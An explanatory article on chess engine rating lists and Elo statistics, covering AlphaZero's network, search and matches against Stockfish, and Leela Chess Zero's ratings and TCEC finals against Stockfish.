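# Neural networks in chess engines and the long-run rating record: AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish's NNUE

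## What does a chess engine's rating measure?

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and picks a move. The best engines now play far above the best humans, so enthusiasts run matches between engines on their own computers and publish the results as rating lists. For decades, every leading engine judged which side stood better using rules that programmers wrote by hand. Between 2017 and 2020, neural networks replaced those rules. A neural network is a large formula whose numbers are adjusted by a computer from examples instead of chosen by a programmer. AlphaZero, a research system from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, came first. The volunteer project Leela Chess Zero followed, and in August 2020 the developers of Stockfish, a free engine near the top of the lists, adopted a small network of their own. The rating lists cover this whole period and are the best record of how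 the change affected playing strength.

### Search and evaluation

The computer scientist Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, divides an engine into three components. One stores the board and generates the legal moves, which mostly affects speed. The other two, the search and the evaluation, choose the move.

The search plays out sequences of moves in the computer's memory. A typical position offers 30 to 40 legal moves. With 36 moves at every turn, looking eight turns ahead (four by each side) means about 2.8 trillion sequences. Alpha-beta search avoids most of that work. Suppose the engine has calculated that White's first candidate move leads to an advantage of 0.3 pawns, and then finds that Black's first reply to the second candidate limits White's advantage to 0.2 pawns. Black's other replies cannot raise that figure, so the engine skips them. If the engine happens to try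 good moves first, the number of sequences falls to nearly its square root, from 2.8 trillion to something like 1.7 million. According to Regan, these cutoffs reduce the effective number of moves per turn to about 6, and engines get it below 2 by also searching less promising moves to a smaller depth, though they may miss something as a result.

The search has to stop somewhere, usually long before checkmate, and there the evaluation puts a number on the position. Engines commonly count in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn. A hand-written evaluation is essentially a sum. Take a position in which White has a rook where Black has a knight and a pawn, White's king has lost part of its pawn cover, and one of Black's pawns is isolated, with no neighbour to defend it. With plausible round figures the sum runs like this:

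| Term | Calculation | Centipawns |
|---|---|---|
| Material | rook 500, minus knight 320, minus pawn 100 | +80 |
| King safety | penalty for White's missing pawn cover | −45 |
| Pawn structure | penalty for Black's isolated pawn | +15 |
| Total | | +50 |

White stands better by half a pawn. Real evaluations had many more terms, including ones for piece mobility and for pawns with a clear path to promotion. Programmers chose the terms, and in later years they set the weights by extensive testing. Each extra term took time that the search could have used, so adding terms did not necessarily make an engine stronger. If a programmer doubled every value in the table, the engine would rank the moves in the same order and play the same game.

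The neural networks replaced this sum. Stockfish kept alpha-beta search, while AlphaZero and Leela also replaced that with a more selective method called Monte Carlo tree search.

### From scores to ratings

A win counts one point and a draw half a point. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for human players, ties the share of points that a player can expect to the difference $D$ between the player's own rating and the opponent's:

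$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

Turned round, the formula gives the rating difference that a score implies:

$$D = 400 \, \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{E}{1-E}\right)$$

If engine A plays 100 games against engine B, winning 40, drawing 48 and losing 12, it scores 64 points, or 64%. The ratio 0.64/0.36 is about 1.78, its base-10 logarithm is about 0.25, and 400 times that is about 100. On the evidence of this match, engine A is about 100 rating points stronger. The estimate would be the same with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, because the formula uses only the total score.

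| Rating difference | Expected score of the stronger engine |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 20 | 52.9% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

Between well-matched engines, one percentage point of score corresponds to about seven rating points. As the rating gap grows, the expected score changes more slowly. Widening the gap from 400 to 500 points raises the stronger engine's expected score by less than four percentage points. Lopsided matches therefore give imprecise estimates of the rating difference, so testers avoid pairing engines more than about 400 points apart.

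They can avoid it because ratings add up along a chain. A score of 64% means odds of 16 to 9. If A has those odds against B, and B has them against C, the system multiplies them and predicts odds of 256 to 81 for A against C. That is 76%, the expected score for a 200-point rating difference. A's actual score may differ, because an engine may do unusually well against one rival, for instance if its makers prepared openings against that rival. Testers therefore try to give each engine many different opponents.

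### The three lists

The oldest list comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, SSDF, which first published one in 1984. Its members run the games at home, at 40 moves in two hours and then 20 moves an hour. Each engine has its own computer, so it can keep calculating during its opponent's turn, which chess programmers call pondering. Each engine also uses its own opening book, the prepared first moves that its makers supply. An eight-core AMD Ryzen 7 1800X was the newest test machine in both *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-12* (2019) and *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020), which makes it easier to compare Stockfish before and after it changed its evaluation between those dates. Slow games limit how many engines the association can test, and the blog post *SSDF* (2012) complained that it had tested very few of the newer programs.

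Two other volunteer groups started in 2005, according to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*, and they play faster games in far larger numbers. The main list of one group, the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), uses a time control of 40/15, meaning 40 moves in 15 minutes, then another 15 minutes for the next 40, on an Intel i7-4770K processor. The testers turn pondering off, disable each engine's own book and start the games from general opening books at most 12 moves deep. Banks reports in *Stockfish 15 64-bit 1CPU and 4CPU Gauntlets for CCRL 40/15* that the list included 1.39 million games by 3,092 programs at the time of those tests. CCRL also keeps a blitz list for much shorter games.

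The Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT), founded by Heinz van Kempen, publishes several rating lists. The main ones, 40/20 and 40/4, cover games without pondering, and separate lists cover games with it. Schüle (2020), in *CEGT*, reported 1.36 million games at 40/20 and 2.76 million at 40/4 in June 2020, a few weeks before Stockfish changed to NNUE. The label 40/20 means 40 moves in 20 minutes on an old computer. In the discussion under the June 2014 edition, which Schüle (2014) posted in *CEGT*, one tester explained that he played 40 moves in 8 minutes on his i7-4770K.

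That conversion lets volunteers with different computers contribute to one list. Under CCRL's older instructions, the tester first timed a standard calculation by an engine called Crafty. The reference machine took 48 seconds and played 40 moves in 40 minutes, so a machine that took 55 seconds got 40 × 55/48, or about 46 minutes, for the same 40 moves. CCRL now uses Stockfish 10 for the timing. The conversion is meant to compensate for differences in hardware, so that two entries differ only in the program.

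Without such a correction, an engine would get a higher rating just for running on a faster computer. SSDF estimated in about 1995 that doubling the clock speed gained an engine about 70 points, and that the same had been true ten years earlier. Adding processors also raises the rating. In June 2014 Schüle listed Stockfish 5 at 3088 on one processor and 3189 on four. The lists therefore rate an engine separately for each number of processors. SSDF has moved to newer machines over the decades, so the rise in its top rating since 1984 reflects both better programs and better computers. The time correction also assumes that all engines run on the same kind of chip, which was true until Leela, which needs a graphics card.

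### What the numbers can carry

Adding 500 points to every rating on a list would leave every prediction unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between ratings. The scale's zero is therefore a convention. SSDF tried to set it by playing several hundred games between computers and Swedish tournament players, but as programs improved it found meaningful games against humans harder to arrange, and even then American ratings ran about 150 points above Swedish ones. Games between engines, as Regan points out, do not connect to the human scale at all, so there is no meaning in the difference between Stockfish 11's rating of 3515 on CEGT's 40/20 list in June 2020 and 2882, the highest rating Magnus Carlsen had reached when Regan wrote.

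The same goes for two lists of engines, even lists from one group. In the June 2014 edition Stockfish 5 on one processor had 3088 at 40/20 and 3124 at 40/4. It had not become 36 points stronger by playing faster; the two lists rest on separate collections of games, each with its own pool of opponents. A rating also moves when the program does not. In June 2020 CEGT lowered its blitz rating of Equinox 3.30, an unchanged program, by 20 points as further games came in. Safe comparisons stay within one edition of one list, where all ratings come out of a single calculation. (How far the lists' differing conditions can alter a measured gain is a matter for the Stockfish 12 figures themselves.)

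Luck also affects ratings. When two equal engines draw half their games, the result of a single game has a standard deviation of about 0.35 points. Over 1,000 games, the average score will be within 2.2 percentage points of 50% about 95% of the time, which is a margin of about 15 rating points either way. Halving that margin takes four times as many games. Published margins are about the same size. For example, Schüle gave Stockfish 5 a margin of ±15 after 1,090 games.

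The margin for a comparison between two engines is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. Larry Kaufman, a developer of the engine Komodo, worked an example from the same 2014 edition. Komodo 7 led Houdini 4 by 20 points, with margins of 15 and 11. The square root of 15² + 11² is 18.6, so the lead just cleared the 95% threshold. Stockfish 5 led Komodo by 15 points, with margins of 27 and 15, which combine to 31, so that lead could easily have been chance. The threshold is 28 for two engines with margins of 20 points each, and 42 if the margins are 30 each. A gap of 25 points between such engines could therefore be chance, but a gap of 100 is too large for this kind of error to explain. The rule is approximate because it treats the two errors as independent, although engines on the same list share opponents.

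Ties like this are normal among the top engines. The CCRL (2026) blitz list of 16 May 2026 rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 ± 10 and the engine Torch at 3785 ± 14.

A 95% interval also misses one time in twenty, so SSDF warned readers that on a list of 60 computers about three ratings are probably wrong, and nobody knows which. Its example was Mephisto Polgar, a dedicated chess computer that entered the list in 1989 at 2057 ± 57 after 94 games and had fallen 84 points, to 1973, after 1,693. SSDF looked at 28 newcomers in early 1994 and found that half had since risen and half had fallen, so new entries were not generally rated too high. But most of those that fell had been near the top. SSDF attributed this to pure chance, but it is to be expected, because an engine with a lucky first run is more likely to appear near the top, and its rating tends to fall as it plays more games. A new engine's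 first rating, especially a record one, therefore deserves some suspicion until the engine has played many more games.

Draws also limit the scale. Regan describes an engine strong enough to draw a fixed share of its games against any opponent. If that share is 80%, the engine always scores at least 40%, and no rival can earn a rating more than 70 points higher by playing it. A share of 80% is realistic, since the ten leading engines on CCRL's blitz list of May 2026 drew between 75% and 90% of their games. Graham Banks, one of CCRL's testers, explained in *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?* (2024) that CCRL and CEGT both start games from balanced openings, from which the top engines search too deeply to outwit each other, so their ratings bunch together. The same improvement in a program can therefore add fewer points among strong engines than among weaker ones.

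### The dates

- **December 2017.** DeepMind presents AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself.
- **January 2018.** Volunteers begin Leela Chess Zero, an attempt to reproduce AlphaZero's method in public.
- **6 August 2020.** Stockfish's developers merge NNUE, an "efficiently updatable" neural network small enough for an ordinary processor, into the engine.
- **2 September 2020.** They release Stockfish 12, the first official version with the network.

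Chess engines had been gaining rating points for decades before they used neural networks, through better hand-written evaluations, better searches and faster machines. Ratings could therefore be expected to rise after September 2020 with or without a neural network. The question is whether they jumped by an amount that would have taken years at the earlier pace, or kept rising at about that pace.

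## How strong was AlphaZero, and why is it on no rating list?

AlphaZero opened the neural-network period in chess, but it never appeared on the SSDF, CCRL or CEGT rating lists because DeepMind did not release the program. Outsiders know its strength only from matches that DeepMind ran and published. The larger and fairer of the two main matches puts it about 50 rating points above Stockfish 8, a version from late 2016. The smaller match, which made headlines in December 2017, suggested a lead of about 100 points.

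The method came from the board game Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had taught itself to play at a superhuman level. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied it with few changes to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). They gave AlphaZero the rules of each game, and it learned the rest by playing against itself.

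### The network

The network receives a position as a stack of 8 × 8 grids, with one cell per square. One grid has a 1 wherever the player to move has a pawn and a 0 everywhere else. Another marks that player's knights, and so on through the six kinds of piece for each side. Two more grids record repetitions, because a position that occurs three times is a draw. The stack holds these 14 grids for the current position and for each of the seven before it. Seven further grids give the side to move, the move number, the four castling rights and the count towards the 50-move draw rule, which makes 119 in all. The input does not include the relative values of the pieces or any measure of king safety.

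The network computes two outputs from the grids. The first, $p$, gives a probability for each of 4,672 moves (64 starting squares times 73 ways of leaving a square), and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. The second, $v$, is the predicted result, on a scale from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. A $v$ of 0.2 corresponds to an expected score of 60%. In AlphaZero, $v$ replaces the centipawn total of a hand-written evaluation.

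The Chessprogramming Wiki's page *AlphaZero* describes the layers in between. The main body has one input layer and then 19 blocks of two layers each. Every layer computes a new set of 256 values for each square from the old values on that square and the squares next to it. Information therefore travels one square per layer, and a rook on a1 can affect the values at h1 only after seven layers. This design suits Go, where neighbouring stones matter most, better than chess, where a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Silver and colleagues therefore had some reason to expect trouble, but the design worked.

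The network also takes a lot of computation to run. Its 19 blocks contain about 22 million adjustable numbers, and the program applies each of them at all 64 squares, so evaluating a single position takes about 1.4 billion multiplications. DeepMind ran the network on tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for this kind of arithmetic. Even so, AlphaZero examined only about 80,000 positions a second in the 2017 match, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

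### The search

With so few positions to spend, AlphaZero has to choose them well. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of positions from the current one by repeating a short cycle. *AlphaViT* (2024), a paper on a later program of the same type, breaks the procedure into four steps:

1. **Select.** Starting from the current position, the search follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated.
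2. **Expand and evaluate.** The network evaluates this position once. The search adds the legal moves to the tree, each with its probability from $p$.
3. **Back up.** The search returns along the path it took, adding $v$ to the running total of every move on it and 1 to each move's visit count. It reverses the sign of $v$ at every other move, because a good result for one player is a bad one for the other.
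4. **Play.** When the time or the allotted number of cycles runs out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

The selection step decides where the effort goes. *Chess AI* (2021) gives the rule in full. In any position, the search picks the move $a$ with the largest value of

$$Q_a + U_a, \qquad U_a = C \, P_a \, \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n_a}$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, and $N$ is the total of these counts over all moves in the position. $Q_a$ is the average evaluation the search has collected after the move, $P_a$ is the probability the network assigned to the move, and $C$ sets the weight of the second term. The search can therefore choose a move because its results have been good, or because the network gave it a high probability and the search has hardly tried it.

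Suppose a position has three legal moves and 100 visits so far, and take $C = 1.5$ for illustration:

| Move | $P$ | Visits | $Q$ | $U$ | $Q + U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.30 | 25 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | −0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Move A has the best average, but the search visits B next because B's average is nearly as good and comes from far fewer visits. If B's next evaluations are poor, its $Q$ falls and the search returns to A. Move C will get a few more visits however bad it looks, because its $U$ grows slowly while the search tries other moves. If the search stopped now, AlphaZero would play A.

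The weight $C$ grows as the search goes on:

$$C = c_{\text{init}} + \log\left(1 + \frac{N + 1}{c_{\text{base}}}\right)$$

The constant $c_{\text{init}}$ is the starting weight, and $c_{\text{base}}$ sets how slowly it grows. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (Czech, Korus and Kersting, 2020) uses DeepMind's value of 19,652 for $c_{\text{base}}$. With that value the logarithm adds only 0.04 after 800 visits but about 3.9 after a million, so a long search spreads over more moves than a short one.

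AlphaZero also combines its evaluations differently from Stockfish. Alpha-beta search assumes the best play for both sides and passes up a single evaluation from the end of that line, so one badly wrong evaluation can lead to a bad move. AlphaZero averages the evaluations of the positions it searches after a move, and Silver and colleagues argued that a network's occasional large errors then tend to cancel. They offered this as a reason why combining a network with this kind of search might succeed where earlier attempts with networks had failed. Earlier programmers had put networks into alpha-beta engines, among them Matthew Lai, whose engine Giraffe reached about the standard of an international master before he joined the AlphaZero team. Those engines could not compete with faster hand-written evaluations. The argument was plausible, but Stockfish's adoption of a network in 2020 showed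 that networks can work well with alpha-beta search too.

### Training

The network began with random numbers, so its first games were nearly random. During training AlphaZero played both sides, running 800 search cycles for each move, which took about 40 milliseconds. It picked moves at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited them, instead of always playing the most visited one. It also added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search. Without this randomness, it might have kept repeating the same games.

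Each finished game supplied two lessons for every position in it. One was the final result $z$, again −1, 0 or +1 for the player to move. The other was $\pi$, the share of visits that the search had given to each move. The training procedure then adjusted the network's numbers, written together as $\theta$, to reduce the quantity

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, this term is 0.64. The second term is large when the network gave low probability to moves that the search favoured. The third is a small penalty, weighted by $c$, on extreme values in $\theta$.

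Much of the improvement comes from the second term. A search of 800 cycles usually finds better moves than the network proposes on its own, and the network learns to propose those moves before any search. The next search then starts from better proposals and finds better moves again. AlphaGo Zero replaced its network only when a new one beat it by a set margin. AlphaZero dropped that test and always played with the latest version of the network.

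AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and 44 million games, and it passed Stockfish after four hours. Newspapers widely repeated the four-hour figure, which depended on 5,000 TPUs generating games the whole time. One of these chips would have needed about five years to do the full nine hours of training.

### The match of 2017

The preprint reported 100 games against Stockfish 8, of which AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. That is a score of 64%, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of about 100 points. Most of the advantage came with the white pieces. AlphaZero won 25 games and drew 25 as White, equivalent to a lead of about 190 points, and won 3 and drew 47 as Black, equivalent to about 20. With only 100 games, the 95% margin on the overall lead is about 33 points either way.

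*The future is here* (Albert Silver, 2017), an early report on the chess site ChessBase, called AlphaZero's opponent the latest and greatest Stockfish. Within a day, readers were complaining in the comments about the match conditions.

Their first complaint was that both programs had a fixed one minute per move. Stockfish normally manages its own time, spending little on an obvious recapture and much more on a difficult choice, and the fixed minute prevented this. It put AlphaZero at less of a disadvantage because AlphaZero's time management was primitive. In the later match, AlphaZero used one-twentieth of its remaining time on each move.

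Stockfish also had too little memory. An alpha-beta engine keeps a hash table of positions it has already examined, so that it doesn't have to search them again when a different order of moves reaches them. Stockfish ran on 64 threads with 1 gigabyte for this table. It searched 70 million positions a second, or about 4.2 billion a minute, which left about a quarter of a byte for each. The blog post *Truth From Zero* (2017) lists this among the criticisms, along with the lack of an opening book and of endgame tablebases, which store perfect play for positions with few pieces. The post still considers it impressive that Stockfish drew nearly three-quarters of the games despite these handicaps.

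Stockfish 8 was also a year old by December 2017, and its developers had improved the engine since. DeepMind had published only ten of the games, all of them wins for AlphaZero, so outsiders could not check how Stockfish had played in the other ninety. The two programs ran on such different machines that nobody could say whether the match was on equal terms.

### The match of 2018

A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full account in *Science*, titled *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. They reported a new match of 1,000 games, in which AlphaZero won 155, drew 839 and lost 6.

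| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64.0% | 57.45% |
| Rating difference | about 100 | about 52 |
| 95% margin | ±33 | ±8 |
| Time for each player | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a game plus 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish's processor | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 cores |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Endgame tablebases | none | up to six pieces |
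| AlphaZero's positions per second | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Stockfish's positions per second | 70 million | 60 million |

The score of 574.5 out of 1,000 gives $400 \log_{10}(0.5745/0.4255)$, or about 52 Elo points. ChessBase's report on the paper described the result as roughly the same as before and gave "+104 Elo", twice the figure calculated from the score. The margins in the table are calculated as if the games were independent. Games that all start from the same position are likely to resemble one another, so the true margins are probably somewhat wider.

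The second figure is the better estimate of AlphaZero's lead. It comes from ten times as many games, and in them Stockfish could manage its own clock and used the settings with which it had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a competition between engines on powerful hardware. The two estimates are 48 points apart and their combined margin of error is about 34, so chance does not easily explain the difference.

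It is harder to say how much of the drop came from removing Stockfish's handicaps. Strong engines tend to draw more often when they have longer to think, and draws pull every score towards 50%. AlphaZero won 96% of the 161 decisive games in the second match, but even winning all of them would have given it a rating lead of only 56 points. Chess.com's *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* also describes the AlphaZero of this match as a new version with its own training run, so both sides had changed.

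According to Chessprogramming Wiki, AlphaZero played the 1,000 games against several versions of Stockfish. If so, 52 points would be an average over different opponents. But the *Science* paper describes a single match against the 2016 champion and reports the matches against other versions as additional. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, reads it the same way.

These additional matches dealt with most of the remaining complaints. AlphaZero beat the newest development version of Stockfish as of 13 January 2018, which was close to Stockfish 9. It also beat a variant of Stockfish with a strong opening book called Cerebellum, though it had no book of its own. To avoid repeating the same game against that book, AlphaZero varied its first moves slightly at random, and it lost some extra games as a result. It won from each of the common human openings that DeepMind tried, and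 from the openings of the 2016 TCEC final. Many of the TCEC openings favour one side, so both programs lost more games there, and McGourty noted that AlphaZero looked vulnerable as Black in them. DeepMind released 210 of the games this time, including draws and losses.

The researchers also cut AlphaZero's time while leaving Stockfish's alone. AlphaZero still came out ahead with one-tenth of the time, 18 minutes plus 1.5 seconds a move against Stockfish's three hours plus 15 seconds a move. It was then examining about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. At one-thirtieth of the time, McGourty reports, Stockfish won. These matches show that AlphaZero's lead did not depend on having all of its computing power. A machine running the network at a tenth of the speed should have produced much the same result.

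They do not settle it, though. Silver and colleagues replied that each program ran on the hardware its makers had designed it for. They also compared one of AlphaZero's four TPUs to a Titan V, a high-end graphics card, but added that the two designs are not directly comparable. Stockfish cannot use either kind of chip, so running both programs on the same machine would have severely handicapped one of them. Fifty-two points is therefore the lead of AlphaZero on four TPUs over Stockfish 8 on 44 processor cores, and it would have been different on other hardware.

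### No entry on any list

Rating-list testers run engines on their own computers, and DeepMind did not release AlphaZero's program or its trained network. It published a description of the method and pseudocode, an outline of the program that a programmer still has to turn into working software. Even with the network, testers would have had to adapt it to run on something other than Google's chips, and the lists' rules for equalising speed covered only ordinary processors.

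Outside volunteers built their own version of AlphaZero, called Leela Chess Zero. According to Haque (2021), Leela passed AlphaZero's published strength in 2020. The rating lists include Leela, under its own name and with its own networks, rather than AlphaZero.

AlphaZero's rating also can't be calculated by adding 52 points to Stockfish 8's list rating, because the lists tested Stockfish 8 on one or a few processor cores and at time controls much shorter than three hours. Stockfish 8 was stronger on 44 cores, and the lists did not rate it on that hardware. An estimate would have to adjust for both the extra cores and the extra time, and the combined error from these adjustments could easily exceed 52 points.

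AlphaZero's published chess matches were also all against versions of Stockfish, whereas a list rating is based on games against many engines. AlphaZero may have exploited weaknesses peculiar to Stockfish, or it might have done even better against other engines, but nobody can tell without games against them.

### The figure of 3500

The AlphaZero preprint includes a small graph of the program's rating during training, which levels off just below 3500. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) read the value off this graph, noting that the graph's labels were unclear, and compared it with the top SSDF ratings of 3529 in 2019 and 3558 in July 2020. On that reading, AlphaZero in 2017 was slightly weaker than the best engines on the SSDF list two or three years later.

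The comparison does not work, because the graph has its own scale. DeepMind ran a tournament between successive versions of AlphaZero and one outside player, Stockfish, at one second a move, and used a program called BayesElo to compute ratings from the results. Such a tournament determines only the differences between ratings, so DeepMind had to assign Stockfish a rating. The preprint says only that this was "anchored to publicly available values", without identifying the list, the edition or the number of processors.

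AlphaZero's estimated rating depends more on which list supplies Stockfish's rating than on the match result. According to *Truth From Zero*, in December 2017 TCEC rated the latest Stockfish at 3226, while CCRL rated the top engines above 3400. Adding the 100 points from the first match to each gives AlphaZero 3326 on TCEC's scale and more than 3500 on CCRL's, from the same games. The TCEC figure could place AlphaZero well below the SSDF leaders and the CCRL figure level with them, but neither comparison would show how strong it was relative to them.

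The lead also depended on the time control, because AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, at least over the range that the preprint tested. A lead measured at one second a move therefore need not hold at one minute, let alone in the slow games that SSDF plays.

The preprint's rating formula uses the exponential function where the Elo formula uses a power of ten. Taken literally, it would give a player with a 400-point lead an expected score of 73% instead of 91%. BayesElo uses the ordinary scale, so this is probably a mistake in the text and not in the ratings.

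### Had Stockfish caught up by version 10?

By the time the *Science* paper appeared in December 2018, Stockfish's developers had released versions 9 and 10. AlphaZero's 52-point lead over Stockfish 8 was not a large one to make up in two years. On CEGT's 40/20 list, Stockfish gained 326 points between version 5 in June 2014 and version 11 in June 2020 if measured from the 2014 entry for four processors, or 427 if measured from the entry for one. That is 54 to 71 points a year. Comparing different editions of the list gives only a rough guide, but it suggests that AlphaZero's lead was worth about a year of Stockfish's ordinary progress.

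At that pace, Stockfish should have caught up with AlphaZero by January 2018, a little over a year after version 8, but that month's development version still lost by a margin that Silver and colleagues described as large. The most likely explanation is that rating-list gains shrink under match conditions. An improvement worth 60 points in fast games on a few cores may be worth much less at three hours a game on 44 cores, where most games end in draws anyway.

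Stockfish 10 had benefited from most of another year of development, and McGourty acknowledged at the time that it might have closed the gap. DeepMind did not publish a match against it. AlphaZero was improving as well. ChessBase reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, had already spoken of a stronger version than the one in the paper.

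## How far did Leela Chess Zero move the top of the lists?

Leela Chess Zero joined the engines at the top of the rating lists but did little to raise the top rating. Anyone can download it, so the lists' testers could rate it, which they never could with AlphaZero. In spring 2018 it came last in the lowest division of TCEC, the engine championship. Less than a year later it lost the final to Stockfish by a single point. Since then, with a good graphics card, it has mostly stayed close to Stockfish, more often slightly behind than ahead.

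### Rebuilding AlphaZero in public

Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, announced Leela Chess Zero on 9 January 2018. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, he adapted it from Leela Zero, a Go program by Gian-Carlo Pascutto that already used DeepMind's method. Its search and training broadly followed AlphaZero's. Volunteers provided the computing power. Their machines downloaded the latest network, ran games in which it played itself, and sent the games to a central server. The server adjusted the network after each batch and sent out the new version.

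According to Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 training* (2018), the first strong series of networks, test 10, had used about 52 million games when it stopped improving in late August 2018. The developers then fixed two bugs and started again from random weights. In October 2018, a training batch was 32,000 games. AlphaZero had needed slightly fewer games than test 10 and had trained in hours, while a Leela series took months.

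Leela consists of a program called Lc0 and a separate file holding the network. Volunteers have trained thousands of networks, and Lc0 plays much better with some than with others. It also plays better on a faster graphics card. A rating for Leela therefore means little unless the reader knows the Lc0 version, the network and the card.

### The first ratings

In TCEC's season 12, which began in April 2018, Leela was listed at 2714, the lowest rating of the 32 engines and 840 points below Stockfish. *TCEC12* (Haworth and Hernandez, 2019) records that it used network 125 and ran on 43 processor threads without a graphics card. On that hardware it played below its nominal rating, scoring 2 points from 28 games, one of them because an opponent crashed. Its seven opponents had an average rating of about 2926, so by the Elo formula its score corresponds to a rating of roughly 2480, or about 2360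 without the crash.

The first CCRL entry had the same handicap. In May, Jukes (2018) reported in *CCRL*, a thread on the project's forum, that the list rated Leela in the 2200s with network 187, while most users put it at about 2700. CCRL had tested it on a processor alone because its tester had no graphics card worth using. Another user pointed out that CCRL's speed correction did not work for graphics cards. A CEGT tester then wrote that his group had the same problem and had yet to agree on a standard card. His only graphics chip ran Leela about twice as fast as one processor core, which he knew was not enough.

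TCEC acquired a machine with two GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards for season 13. By August 2018 Leela, with a later network, had won the division in which it had just come last, scoring 22 out of 28. Its performance relative to the average opponent had risen by about 670 rating points in four months. Part of the gain came from the cards, and part from an easier field, since the two strongest engines in the division had been promoted. In season 14 Leela won three divisions in a row and met Stockfish in the final, which ended in February 2019. Stockfish won 10 games, lost 9 and drew 81.

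SSDF did not list a program tested on a graphics card until 2021, when it added Lc0 0.26.3, running on an Nvidia RTX 3060 Ti (Sandin, 2021, *THE SSDF RATING LIST 2021-07-28*). Lc0 used network 67362, whose main body has about three and a half times as many adjustable numbers as AlphaZero's. After 320 games, Lc0 entered the list in first place with a rating of 3581, 8 points above Stockfish 13.

### The training curve

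The project's website charts Leela's progress, and readers who took the chart for a rating list overestimated that progress. The chart sets the first network of a training run at zero. Each new network plays a match against a recent one, and the chart adds the resulting rating difference to the running total.

Errors build up in such a chain. If every match had a margin of 10 points either way, the total after 100 networks would have a margin of about 100. Those errors are as likely to lower the curve as to raise it, but self-play also tends to exaggerate gains compared with matches against other engines, as the Leela Chess Zero project's own FAQ warns. This is probably because two successive networks have learned almost the same things. When the newer one has corrected a mistake, it repeatedly plays an opponent that still makes it. Stockfish may never have made that mistake, so the correction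 wins fewer points against Stockfish.

For *Leela Chess Zero Rating List (CCRL Estimate)*, a volunteer called AlwaysHasIt ran Leela's networks on a GTX 980 Ti card against conventional engines of similar strength. They played one-minute games, usually 150 of them, and AlwaysHasIt converted the results to the scale of CCRL's 40/4 list.

| Network | Self-play rating | CCRL estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 41350 | 3028 | 3418 |
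| 42000 | 3154 | 3487 |
| 42700 | 3275 | 3492 |
| Gain, first to last | 247 | 74 |

The self-play gain is more than three times the gain against other engines. Between networks 42000 and 42700 the curve rose by 121 points while the estimate rose by 5. (The self-play ratings are lower than the estimates only because the two scales have different zeros.)

Network 42700 had the highest estimate of all Leela's networks, but luck probably helped it, since the estimates have a margin of error of about 20 points between networks. Averaging the five networks numbered 41350 to 41500 and the four numbered 42500 to 42700 reduces the effect of luck. Between these two groups, the self-play gain is about 212 points and the outside gain about 44, so self-play exaggerated the gain nearly fivefold.

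The curve could also mislead in the other direction. Over several hundred networks in 2018, it fell steeply while tests against other engines showed Leela holding level or improving. One of these tests played Leela against Stockfish 9 and limited Leela to 100 positions a move. The limit made the test quick enough to run on many networks, though its absolute ratings understated Leela's strength in normal play.

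AlwaysHasIt's list also estimates Leela's strength on one ordinary graphics card in 2019. Its highest estimate, 3492, was level with Stockfish 8 on four processors (3490) and 78 points below Stockfish 10 (3570). The list marks network 42000 as the first to beat AlphaZero, but it rated that network only 7 points above its estimate for AlphaZero on the same card (3480), a gap well within the error.

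### The finals against Stockfish

Leela did better in TCEC, where it had several graphics cards. It won the season 15 final in May 2019, missed the season 16 final, and won again in season 17. The table gives Stockfish's results in every final against Leela from season 15 to season 26. The dates are those of the Stockfish version, except for season 15, which has the date of the match.

| Season | Date | Stockfish won | Stockfish lost | Drawn | Stockfish's lead (Elo) |
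|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | May 2019 | 7 | 14 | 79 | −24 ± 31 |
| 17 | April 2020 | 12 | 17 | 71 | −18 ± 38 |
| 18 | June 2020 | 23 | 16 | 61 | +25 ± 43 |
| 19 | September 2020 | 18 | 9 | 73 | +32 ± 36 |
| 20 | January 2021 | 14 | 8 | 78 | +21 ± 33 |
| 21 | July 2021 | 19 | 7 | 74 | +42 ± 35 |
| 23 | October 2022 | 27 | 10 | 63 | +60 ± 42 |
| 24 | April 2023 | 20 | 16 | 64 | +14 ± 41 |
| 25 | October 2023 | 27 | 23 | 50 | +14 ± 49 |
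| 26 | May 2024 | 31 | 17 | 52 | +49 ± 49 |

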